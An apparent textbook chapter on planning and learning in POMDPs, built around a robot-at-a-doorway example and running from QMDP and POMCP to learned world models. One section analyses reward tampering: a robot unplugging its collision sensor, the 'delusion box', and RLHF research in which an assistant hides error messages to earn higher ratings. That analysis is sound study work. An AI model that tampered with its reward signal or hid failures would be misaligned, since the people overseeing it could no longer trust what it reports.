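The same assumption can also stop the robot from ever looking. Suppose it gets a third action, "wait", which gives no sensor report for that step and has a reward of −0.9. QMDP assumes the state will become known either way, so it ranks waiting above looking at every belief. While the robot waits, its belief drifts from 0.30 towards one third and never gets low enough for it to cross. It therefore waits forever, for a reward 0.1 higher per step than looking. QMDP works better when useful observations arrive whatever the agent does. Its values are never below the optimal ones, so planners can also use them as an upper bound.

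### Searching a tree of histories

The methods so far aim for a policy before the agent acts. An online planner instead works out the next action from the current belief, acts, and plans again. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, which does this by simulation. It builds a tree whose nodes are possible histories, and each simulation has five steps:

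1. Draw a state at random from the particles that represent the current belief.
2. At each history h in the tree, choose the action a with the highest score V(ha) + c√(ln N(h) / N(ha)). V(ha) is the average total reward after taking a at h, and N counts earlier visits.
3. Run the simulator to get the next state, the report and the reward. The report determines which branch to follow.
4. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree, add it, and finish the simulation with a simple rule such as random actions.
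5. Update the averages along the path.

The square root in step 2 is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose 80 of the first 100 simulations at the doorway began with a look and averaged 3.5, while 20 began by crossing and averaged 1.0. With c = 10, the scores are 5.9 for looking and 5.8 for crossing, so the next simulation begins with a look, but the search will soon try crossing again.

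Each simulation contains a definite hidden state, but the tree branches only on actions and reports, so the plan avoids QMDP's error of relying on information the robot won't have. Silver and Veness proved that the values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, if the belief is correct, the horizon is finite and c is suitable.

POMCP needs only a simulator, not tables of T and Z. Silver and Veness reported strong play in a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. However, POMCP can miss rare disasters. If an outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each simulation, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in any of 5,000 simulations, and the planner will then act as if it couldn't happen.

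POMCP also updates the belief by simulation, keeping only the particles whose simulated report matches the real one. After a first look that detects motion, 32% of simulated reports match, so the robot needs about 3,150 simulations to collect 1,000 particles. With camera images, almost none would match. Schäfers and colleagues note that some later planners group similar observations, but this is hard to do with images without losing information. Even with simple observations, particles can run out after many updates, so Silver and Veness add noise to the ones that remain.

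### Memory without a belief

To follow the best doorway policy, the robot only has to remember whether it needs one or two more quiet looks. The count starts at one, goes to two after any motion, and drops by one with each quiet report. This kind of policy is called a finite-state controller. Here it does exactly as well as tracking the belief, and the robot doesn't have to compute probabilities while acting.

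Kaelbling and colleagues extract such controllers from solved POMDPs. In their best-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a treasure. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The optimal controller listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five, so worse sensors require more memory and more time.

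For some problems, no finite memory is enough to act optimally. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) instead looks for the best controller of a given size. It shows that this search is also intractable in general, but that restricting the problem or the controller can make it much easier.

Deep reinforcement learning can replace the controller with a recurrent neural network, which learns from rewards what to keep in memory. This needs no hand-written T or Z, but Schäfers and colleagues point out that training often takes a lot of data and computation and produces policies that are hard to explain or verify. At the doorway, the network's memory might contain everything relevant, but it wouldn't automatically give an engineer the probability that someone is there, a number the engineer could compare with a risk limit.

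### How hard the problem is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected total reward is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs whose horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and computer scientists believe that none of them can be solved in polynomial time. For a fully observable MDP, the same question can be answered in polynomial time. Even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal POMDP policy with polynomial time and memory at each step.

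Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that, for problems without a fixed end, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. This holds with or without discounting.

Both results concern whole classes of problems, and an individual problem can be easy. The doorway problem has no fixed end and no discounting, yet four lines solve it exactly. Discounting also makes good approximations computable. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −10 and 10, everything after the first 149 steps changes the total by less than 0.1. A planner can therefore ignore those steps and solve a finite problem, though it may still be far too large to solve in practice.

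### When reward depends on what is seen

So far the reward has depended on the hidden state. A planner with a model can compute the expected reward Σₛ b(s) R(s,a) without anyone measuring whether a collision took place. But a robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward signal, and whatever supplies that signal has to rely on observations.

Suppose the designer fits a bumper that detects every collision. The robot receives 10 for crossing if the bumper registers nothing, and −20 if it registers a hit. While the bumper works, this is the same as a reward on the state. But suppose the robot can unplug the bumper before its first look, for a reward of −1. It can then cross at once for a guaranteed total of 9, which is more than the 4.36 it could expect with the bumper connected and the 8.5 expected for a robot at a glass door. If we count the collisions that the bumper no longer detects,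 the expected total is 0.

A planner with a reward on the state and a correct model would calculate a value of 0 for unplugging the bumper and leave it alone. The POMDP framework also allows a reward based on the bumper's signal. If the modeller includes the bumper's reading in the state, that signal becomes an ordinary reward R(s,a), and this poor choice of R makes unplugging the bumper the optimal policy.

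Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the argument general with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. If the agent doesn't use it, it can expect some average reward r̄ in a world that has a box, and at most 1 in a world that doesn't, so at most Pr̄ + (1 − P) overall. Using the box is therefore better whenever

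P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, a probability of two thirds is enough. If r̄ is 0.9, the agent has to be 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. One pursues a goal defined by its observations. The other tries to predict its observations, and the box lets it make them trivial to predict. An agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. They conclude that this last kind may be the best design for a general AI. That doesn't follow, because an agent can learn accurately about the world while doing things in it that nobody wants.

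The argument assumes that the agent is idealised, with unlimited computing power, that it has explored enough to find the box, that using the box carries no penalty, and that nothing outside can interfere with the agent's program. A real system may never discover how to tamper with its reward, or the penalty for tampering may exceed the gain. The robot at the doorway would leave the bumper connected if unplugging it carried a penalty of more than about 5.6.

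In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that designers should define an agent's goals on its model of the environment instead of on its observations, which in a POMDP means defining reward on the state. This requires an accurate model, but he argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. In the doorway example, Hibbard's approach works as long as the model includes the fact that an unplugged bumper never registers a hit. If the model treats the lack of a registered hit as proof that there was no collision, the robot will believe it has crossed safely, and a reward on the state will favour unplugging the bumper just as a reward on the bumper's signal did. Reward predictors learned from data can have the same flaw.

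### Human feedback on partial observations

Many language models get their reward signal from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare pairs of outputs or runs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to maximise the predicted reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did.

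Suppose an evaluator sees observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and usually prefers the run with the higher expected reward under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns how good each run looks to the evaluator. Let J be a policy's true expected total reward and J_obs the expected total reward as it appears to the evaluator. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a run's reward, and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

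If the truly best policy does not maximise J_obs and the policy RLHF favours does not maximise J, then the RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it. They call a lower E⁻ overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Their theorem requires the observations to be a deterministic function of the state.

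They illustrate both with a software assistant whose user sees only a log. If an installation may fail, the assistant can suppress the error messages, and a user who trusts a clean log will rate the run too highly. If a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, a suspicious user may assume the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print long reports that the user does not want.

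In the doorway example, the result of training depends on the evaluator's belief. Suppose the robot's owner rates each run from its duration and the bumper's log. When the bumper was unplugged, the owner assumes that a collision happened with probability h, and so values the run at 10 − 30h − 1. If h is below 0.155, this value exceeds 4.36 and training will favour unplugging the bumper. The true probability is 0.3, and an owner who knew that would rate these runs correctly. Lang and colleagues likewise find that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows the system's policy and reasons perfectly about its effects, but they consider this unrealistic.

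One remedy is to include the evaluator's limited view in the reward learning. Lang and colleagues tested this on small versions of the installation problem with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected method found it in three. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation looked the same with or without suppressed error messages, so the comparisons could be used to estimate only an average of the two values. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate them.

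Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of larger systems, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had a partial view or little time. Lang and colleagues suggest giving evaluators full access to some of the runs, which costs more per comparison, or finding ways to question the system about what evaluators can't see. Questioning the system works only if its answers are reliable, which an evaluator who can't see the state can't check directly.

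## Learning the hidden state and the model together

In every model so far, a person named the states in advance, for example "present" and "absent". Suppose instead that the robot has only a log of its actions, sensor reports and rewards from many runs. The log doesn't record whether anyone was behind the door.

The log still contains traces of the hidden state. The robot's second look reports motion 55% of the time if the first look did, and 21% of the time if it didn't. The sensor is the same in both cases, so something that persists between looks must be affecting the reports. A model will predict the next report better if its memory tracks this hidden factor, although nothing in the log identifies it as a person.

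### The recurrent state-space model

The best-known systems that learn this way are the Dreamer agents. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a group of neural networks that share a memory:

- The memory is updated from the previous step: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
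- The encoder infers a latent state with the current observation: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- The dynamics predictor guesses the latent state without it: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- The decoder reconstructs the observation: ôₜ ~ p(ôₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- The reward predictor estimates the reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- The continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The memory hₜ is a list of numbers that the network computes without randomness. The latent state zₜ is a set of discrete variables sampled from probabilities that a network outputs.

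When the robot looks, the model first updates its memory and predicts the latent state, ẑₜ. The encoder then receives the observation and infers zₜ, from which the decoder and the other two predictors produce their outputs. To simulate a future, the model skips the encoder and uses ẑₜ in place of zₜ, so it can run for many steps without an observation.

All the networks train together on recorded sequences, by minimising the sum over time steps of L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep, where:

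L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is small when the model accurately reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and the end of the episode. Minimizing it forces information about each observation into zₜ, because the decoder receives that observation only through zₜ.

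KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the latent state inferred with the observation to the one predicted without it. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the training algorithm treat the term in its brackets as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the prediction towards the inferred state, which teaches the model its dynamics. L_rep moves the encoder's output towards the prediction, which makes latent states easier to predict.

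If L_rep has too much weight, the encoder can drop details that matter. Hafner and colleagues explain that earlier models needed a large weight for cluttered 3D scenes, to simplify the latent state, and a small weight for games in which a single pixel can matter. They found that a small weight works across environments if training also ignores any divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which is why the loss includes max(1, ·). This floor also discourages latent states that are trivial to predict because they contain almost no information.

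The floor can make the model's probabilities wrong when observations are very simple. Suppose the latent state at the doorway is a single yes-or-no variable recording the sensor report. Before the first report, the dynamics predictor should give "motion" a probability of 31.7%. But any probability between about 36% and 64% keeps the divergence below 1 nat whichever report arrives, so the whole range gets the lowest possible loss, while 31.7% gets a higher one. Imagined looks would then detect motion too often. The effect matters less when each observation adds much more than a nat of information.

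### Learning to act inside the model

Dreamer learns its behaviour from imagined sequences. An actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates the total reward that will follow, both using hₜ and zₜ as input. The imagined sequences are only 16 steps long, which limits compounding errors, and the critic estimates the reward beyond that point. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, more than 95% of the value of a steady stream of rewards comes after those 16 steps, so learning depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. In the real environment, the agent follows the actor without planning ahead.

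DreamerV2 introduced the discrete latent states. According to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), it was the first model-based agent to reach human-level performance on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed paper *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. To their knowledge, it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to collect diamonds from recordings alone, without playing the game during training.

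*TransDreamerV3* (2025) objects that DreamerV3 completes the diamond task only occasionally, and suggests that the RSSM may lack long-term memory. The 2023 DreamerV3 paper says that DreamerV3 finds diamonds reliably, but it counts how many trained agents ever found one, which is a weaker standard than finding one in every game.

### Matching the RSSM to the POMDP

Despite the name "latent state", hₜ and zₜ are closer to the belief than to the hidden state s. The encoder receives only the memory and the latest observation, so zₜ cannot contain more information about who is behind the door than the robot's history does. Given the same history, the encoder outputs the same probabilities whether or not someone is there.

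| Part of the RSSM | Nearest part of the POMDP | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and latent state | Belief, b | Unnamed numbers instead of a probability for each state |
| Encoder, with the memory update | Belief update | Learned instead of computed by Bayes' rule |
| Dynamics predictor | T and Z combined | Predicts how the next observation will change the latent state |
| Decoder | Z | Reconstructs an observation that the latent state already reflects |
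| Reward predictor | R, averaged over the belief | Learned from the rewards received |
| Continue predictor | End of the episode, usually part of T | A separate output |
| Actor and critic | Policy and V | Both work on latent states |

Because an RSSM combines T and Z, an engineer can't replace one of them alone. If the owner fits a better sensor, a hand-written doorway model needs two new numbers in Z, and the probabilities of arriving and leaving stay the same. An RSSM has to learn from new recordings how the new sensor's reports relate to everything else.

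The latent state is also not a calibrated belief. To get the probability that someone is behind the door, an engineer would have to train a classifier on hₜ and zₜ with examples labelled by hand. (A classifier for forbidden outcomes needs such labels too.)

*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024) points out that a recurrent network may lose information when it compresses the history. Researchers have tried to prevent this with extra training tasks, such as reconstructing observations or predicting distant ones, but none of these guarantees that the memory keeps enough information to choose the best action. Avalos and colleagues offer such a guarantee by learning an explicit latent POMDP and a network that approximates the exact belief update in it. Their method needs the true state during training, which could come from a simulator's memory or from extra laboratory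 sensors. In the doorway example, this would mean keeping a second camera behind the door until training is finished.

### What the latent state has to predict

A latent state keeps whatever helps with its training task, so the choice of task decides what it can discard. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer's pixel reconstruction requires all information about the observations to pass through the model's hidden state. At the frosted door, the latent state would have to include the colour of a visitor's coat and the dirt on the glass. It could still miss a warning light that covers 4 of the image's 4,096 pixels, because getting those pixels wrong adds very little to the reconstruction error.

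DeepMind's MuZero learns a latent state without reconstructing observations. One network turns recent observations into the latent state, a second predicts the next latent state and the reward for a given action, and a third predicts the value and the likely best actions. A tree search uses these predictions in place of a simulator. Training compares the predictions with the rewards that followed, later estimates of value and the actions the search ranked highest. The survey *World Models* credits MuZero with superhuman performance in several difficult domains without access to their rules.

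Such a model can ignore the coat and the dirt, but it can also discard facts that become important later. Suppose either one person or a group of three may be behind the door, and any collision gives −20. If groups come and go as single people do, a model trained on reward and value can treat the two cases alike. If the owner then makes the penalty grow with the number of people, the model has to learn a new latent state. A model trained to reconstruct images may already encode the number of people, so that only its reward predictor needs retraining. Rare rewards also provide little information, since a robot that has never crossed has no collisions to learn from.

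In Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder E turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers. A predictor P then predicts the next embedding, rather than pixels or reward, from the current embedding and the action. In its simplest form, training minimises ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖². An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would make this error zero, so the method needs an additional rule to prevent that. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* attributes JEPA's appeal to not having to model unpredictable noise in the environment.

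But the agent may need to know something unpredictable. Suppose an embedding contains a 1 if someone is visible in the doorway and a 0 if not. If the doorway was empty a step earlier, someone arrives 10% of the time, so even the best predictor has an average squared error of 0.09. Leaving people out of the embedding removes this error. Requiring embeddings to vary can keep them from all becoming identical, but they could vary with the time of day instead of with whether someone is visible.

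LeCun argues that reconstruction wastes capacity on irrelevant visual details. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels should not be the final goal but considers reconstruction useful for finding out what a compressed representation has lost. For example, an engineer could train a decoder on a finished JEPA model and check whether people appear in the decoded images. The team adds that only testing can settle how important reconstruction is.

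Results so far favour different methods in different settings. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* reports that DreamingV2, a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, outperformed DreamerV2 by over 30% on tasks with a simulated robot arm. MuDreamer also drops the pixel loss. The *World Models* survey lists Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) among the large pretrained models that robots can use for planning. Two 2026 models, SkyJEPA for drones and BeJEPA for humanoids, apply the JEPA approach to control. None of these comparisons changes only the training target, so they don't establish which target is best.

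### A POMDP written as code

A neural network's latent variables have no names, which makes them hard to check. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a large language model write the POMDP as a program. The program contains the starting distribution, T, Z and R, so an engineer can read it and a standard planner can use it.

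Most earlier systems that write world models as code assume that the agent can see the full state. POMDP Coder (Curtis and colleagues, 2025) handles hidden states, but it receives the true states after each episode. Pinductor, the system of Six and colleagues, gets only actions, observations, rewards and signals that an episode has ended. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, a small set of recorded episodes and a schema, which lists the fields that make up states, actions and observations. It writes several candidate programs.
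2. A particle filter draws states from a candidate's starting distribution and moves them with its dynamics, using the recorded actions. The program predicts an observation for each particle.
3. The filter weights each particle by exp(−d/κ), where d is the distance between the predicted and recorded observations and κ controls how strict the comparison is.
4. The candidate's score is the average log-likelihood of the recorded observations under the filter's updated beliefs.
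5. The language model receives one candidate's code and score, a list of its failures and the situations in which the candidates disagree about what happens next. It writes revised versions, and the process repeats.

When choosing which program to revise, Pinductor gives a bonus to rarely tried candidates, as POMCP does for rarely tried actions. It picks the final program from those whose scores are close to the best. It then uses that program to track a belief and to plan, and revises it again after each new episode.

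The soft weights in step 3 are necessary because the programs usually predict a single observation, and a strict filter would reject every particle whose prediction differed at all from the actual observation. In the grid worlds, where κ is 0.2, a particle that predicts seven of eight visible cells correctly keeps about 13% of the weight of a perfect match.

In random worlds, the score can fail to penalise a program that guesses. The score averages over particles after the filter has favoured those that match, so it doesn't measure the probability the program assigned to the data in advance, as Six and colleagues acknowledge. At the doorway, if a program chose "motion" or "no motion" by a fair coin toss, about half its particles would match each report. The filter would keep those, and the program would score about as well as the correct one. The weakness matters less in a deterministic grid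 world, where random guesses rarely match a whole view with the ten particles Pinductor uses.

### How well Pinductor worked

Six and colleagues tested Pinductor on three kinds of task. The first was a set of five grid worlds from MiniGrid, in which the agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch and has to reach a goal. In some worlds it also has to avoid lava, find its way through four rooms or fetch a key. The second was Block, in which a gripper rearranges six blocks in three columns but sees only the column it is at. The third was the game MineSweeper.

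For each grid world, Pinductor started from ten recorded episodes. They were chosen by hand to include failures as well as successes, since a set of perfect runs would never show what lava does. Block had 15 starting episodes and MineSweeper 50. Pinductor then played three more episodes. DreamerV3 played 1,000, either from scratch or with the same starting episodes in its training data. The table gives the share of episodes each method won:

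| Task | True model, same planner | POMDP Coder | Pinductor | DreamerV3 with starting episodes | DreamerV3 from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Corners | 93% | 80% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| Lava | 90% | 90% | 83% | 39% | 0% |
| Unlock | 100% | 70% | 53% | 87% | 0% |
| Four rooms | 80% | 60% | 80% | 91% | 0% |
| Block | 97% | 100% | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| MineSweeper, easy | 60% | 67% | 67% | 20% | 29% |

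Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder overall, although it never saw the true states. Both were tested on 30 episodes per task, so the difference on Corners is a single episode, but the gap on Block is much larger. On the medium and hard versions of MineSweeper, even the true model won at most 3% of games with this filter and planner, so a better learned model would not have helped.

The paper's claim that Pinductor needs up to 330 times fewer episodes than DreamerV3 is based on 3 episodes versus 1,000. If the ten starting episodes are counted for both, the ratio on the grid worlds is about 78. Pinductor also had a written description of each task and its language model's prior training. DreamerV3 had neither, but when given the starting episodes it still won more often than Pinductor on Corners, Unlock, Four rooms and Block.

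Because the models are programs, Six and colleagues could compare them with the true environment in every reachable state. On Block, the errors came from the rule for what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. The gripper never tried this in the 780 recorded steps, so the data could not show whether it would stop there or reappear at the other end. Some programs had it reappear, which made them wrong about a sixth of all transitions. Episodes played with such a program earned no reward, while those played with an exact program earned 0.257 on average, almost the same as the true model's 0.259. Further play did not reliably correct the error, and in three of the ten runs Pinductor started with an exact program and later revised it into a wrong one.

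On Lava, by contrast, half the runs ended with an inexact program and still averaged 0.457, compared with 0.514 for the exact ones. The inexact programs treated lava as impassable, but in the real game the agent can enter it, which ends the episode. The best plan avoids lava under either rule. An error in T does harm only if it makes a bad action look best, as a false shortcut around the end of the row does.

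### What the language model has to be given

Pinductor starts with a schema of state variables, which for a grid world includes fields such as the grid, the agent's position and direction, and the object it carries. The language model must infer how these change, how the world begins and what earns a reward. People also write the measure of distance between observations for each family of tasks, though this takes only a few lines. In early tests on CartPole, which has continuous measurements, both Pinductor and POMDP Coder did poorly.

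Pinductor also performed worse in every environment tested when Six and colleagues replaced the names of environments and objects with less informative labels. POMDP Coder's performance fell less, perhaps because the true states gave it information that didn't depend on names. Removing the task description cut Pinductor's average reward from 0.594 to zero on Lava and from 0.433 to 0.130 on Four rooms. But on Block, giving the classes in the code generic names made no detectable difference.

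These results raise the possibility that the language model has memorized the benchmark. In the test with uninformative labels, its output mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs. But memorization alone was not enough. Programs from a single request, with no revision, won 8% of episodes on Lava and 5% on Four rooms, compared with 83% and 80% for the full system. Performance also depended on the language model. With Qwen3 14B, a small model, the system won only 10% of episodes on Lava, compared with 83% and 87% with the larger Qwen3.6 Plus and Claude Opus 4.7.

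Six and colleagues also gave the language model only the actions and observations, with the class names removed, and asked it to describe the world. On Block, it identified six blocks in stacks and the actions that picked them up and put them down. On Lava, it never identified the lava as dangerous, because the data contained no rewards. It never recognised MineSweeper, and one of its guesses was a card-matching game.

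### World models for software agents

A language-model agent that works in a company's software faces a hidden state of a different size. The state is the whole workspace, which may include millions of files, customer records, settings and logs. The agent sees only the result of its latest command, such as a record or an error message. Writing out the state is impractical, so these world models usually predict the next observation directly. In POMDP terms, they combine T and Z:

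P(o' | s, a) = Σₛ' Z(o'|s') T(s'|s,a)

The formula still depends on s, which the model doesn't have, and the latest observation alone is a poor substitute. When a second look at the doorway detects no motion, the probability that a third look will detect motion is 19% if the first look also detected none and 31% if the first look detected motion. A model given only the latest observation has to predict the same probability in both cases.

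*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, October 2026) lets the world model look up what it needs. The aim is for an agent to try several sequences of actions in simulation and carry out the best one. Trying them in the real workspace would be unsafe, because a file deleted in one attempt would be missing in the others. The agent could use copies instead, but copying a large workspace may be impossible or forbidden.

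For each imagined action, their simulator can make up to six read-only queries to the real workspace before predicting the result. It might open a customer record to find the account, then the account to find the policy that applies, then the policy to find an exception. It can also run short Python programs, for instance to replace a phrase in a document exactly instead of rewriting the whole text from memory.

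Li and colleagues prove that choosing each read after seeing the result of the previous one can greatly reduce the number of reads needed. If the relevant fact lies at the end of D lookups, each leading to one of K possible items, the simulator needs at most D + 1 reads, while a system that must choose all its reads in advance needs a number roughly proportional to Kᴰ. With three lookups and ten possible items at each, the simulator needs at most 4 reads and the other system needs several hundred or more.

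They tested the method on simulated customer service, everyday apps and office work. The table gives the success rates when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the underlying model and the agent chose among 16 simulated attempts:

| World model | Retail customer service | Hardest app tasks | Office tasks with three apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction from a fixed prompt | 14.0% | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Trained to simulate software | 62.3% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
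| Read-only queries | 79.8% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

Averaged across all the tests, the method beat the fixed prompt by 40 percentage points and the trained model by 12. Part of this lead must come from the simulator's extra information, since it could read the real workspace while making its predictions.

The method also assumes that the workspace doesn't change while the simulator is reading it. In a shared workspace, a colleague might edit the customer record between the simulation and the real action. The simulator also has to keep track of the effects of the actions it simulates, because those effects don't appear in the real files.

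Where live queries are impossible, the model has to learn from recorded experience. *How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) compares fine-tuning, which changes the language model's weights so that it predicts the recorded observations, with retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the five most similar recorded steps in the prompt. Formally, both predict the next observation from the latest observation and the action. To make up for some of the missing history, the household and text-adventure tasks included the room, the inventory and the available commands in every observation.

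In each test, an agent proposed five actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose the action whose predicted result it rated highest. Fine-tuning led to higher rewards than retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations of four language models and five environments, but retrieval did clearly better in Chameleon, a game of bluffing. Retrieval also needed less data. In two environments, it came close to its best performance with 40 recorded steps, while fine-tuning began to work only at around 80 and kept improving with more.

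Even by a generous measure, the five retrieved examples included the most useful one no more than about 70% of the time. Ashok and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to use retrieved examples, always taken from other episodes so that it couldn't copy the answer. This hybrid was the best method in 17 of the 20 combinations. It achieved 77% of the reward possible with perfect predictions, compared with 60% for the next best method.

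A poor world model can be worse than none. On a simulated shopping site, an agent using Gemma-4-31B scored 0.90 without a world model, where 1 is the score with perfect predictions. Its score fell to 0.60 when it used the same language model as a world model without fine-tuning, and rose to 0.94 with fine-tuning. An agent using the much weaker Llama3-8B scored 0.04 without a world model and 0.49 with a fine-tuned one.

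More accurate predictions did not always lead to better decisions either. In the text adventures with Llama3-8B, a judging model rated retrieval's predictions the most accurate (4.15 out of 10), ahead of fine-tuning (4.04) and an untrained model (3.40). The agent's rewards were in the reverse order, at 0.11 with retrieval, 0.15 with fine-tuning and 0.16 with the untrained model. These differences in reward are small, but Ashok and colleagues also found that retrieval was on average more accurate but less useful than fine-tuning in negotiations. A judge that compares texts gives credit for every correct detail of a room, including details that don't depend on the agent's action.

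## How far observations determine the hidden state

A model trained only on actions and observations can predict every future observation correctly and still be wrong about the hidden state, such as who is behind a door. More data of the same kind does not help, because worlds with different hidden states can produce the same observations.

### Different worlds, identical data

Suppose the robot has only looked at the solid door and never crossed. The doorway model used so far fits its log of reports perfectly, but a second model fits just as well. In the second model, people come and go at the same rates and the sensor is equally accurate, but each report describes the doorway at the start of the look instead of at the end, and the starting probability that someone is there is 0.31 instead of 0.30. In both models, the first report describes a doorway that is occupied with probability 0.31,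 and the later reports follow the same dynamics from there, so every sequence of reports has the same probability.

After one quiet look, the risk that someone is there now is 9.1% in the original model. In the delayed model, 9.1% was the risk one step ago, and the prediction step raises it to 16.4%. With a reward of −20 for a collision, the expected reward for crossing is 7.3 in the original model and 5.1 in the delayed model.

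A third model swaps the two states. Someone is there at the start with probability 0.7, leaves with probability 0.1 and arrives with probability 0.2, and the sensor reports motion 10% of the time when someone is there and 80% when no one is. This also gives every sequence of reports the same probability. All three models predict motion on the next look with probability 21% after one quiet look and 55% after one report of motion, but they attach different risks to these reports:

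| Model | Someone there after a quiet look | Someone there after motion | Motion reported during a first knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 78% | 10% |
| Delayed sensor | 16% | 65% | 32% |
| Swapped states | 91% | 22% | 80% |

Two models M and M' are observationally equivalent if, for every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations,

P_M(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) = P_M'(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ)

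Here the agent sets the actions, as with "do" in the section on dynamics. If it chooses them by a policy instead, the policy's probabilities multiply both sides by the same factor, so every history is still equally likely in the two models. An engineer who considers the models equally plausible at the start will therefore still do so after any number of observations.

The definition depends on which actions and observations are available, and adding an action or observation can break the equivalence. The last column of the table shows the effect of a new action. Suppose the robot can knock, which takes one step and always clears the doorway, and the sensor reports as it does during a look. The report describes the doorway after the knock in the original model and before the knock in the delayed model. In the original model, the sensor therefore reports motion only by mistake. A few dozen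 first knocks would probably be enough to tell the models apart. A second sensor without a delay would also distinguish them, as would labels from somebody who opens the door and records who is there.

Prior knowledge can be enough to choose between the models without new data. A data sheet that rules out a delay eliminates the second model, and the assumption that people set off the sensor more often than empty doorways do eliminates the third. But the robot can't confirm either assumption from the log. If the data sheet is wrong, the robot will still predict its sensor readings perfectly but will collide more often than it expects.

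### Replacing hidden states with predictions

Predictive state representations (PSRs), which Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in the early 2000s, replace the hidden state with the probabilities of "tests". A test pairs a sequence of actions with a sequence of observations, and its probability is the chance that those observations will follow if the agent takes those actions. A PSR keeps the probabilities of a few core tests and can calculate all the others from them.

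For a robot that only looks, a single number is enough, the probability m that the next look will detect motion. It starts at 0.317, and each report changes it:

after motion: m' = 0.73 − 0.056 / m

after no motion: m' = (0.156 − 0.03m) / (1 − m)

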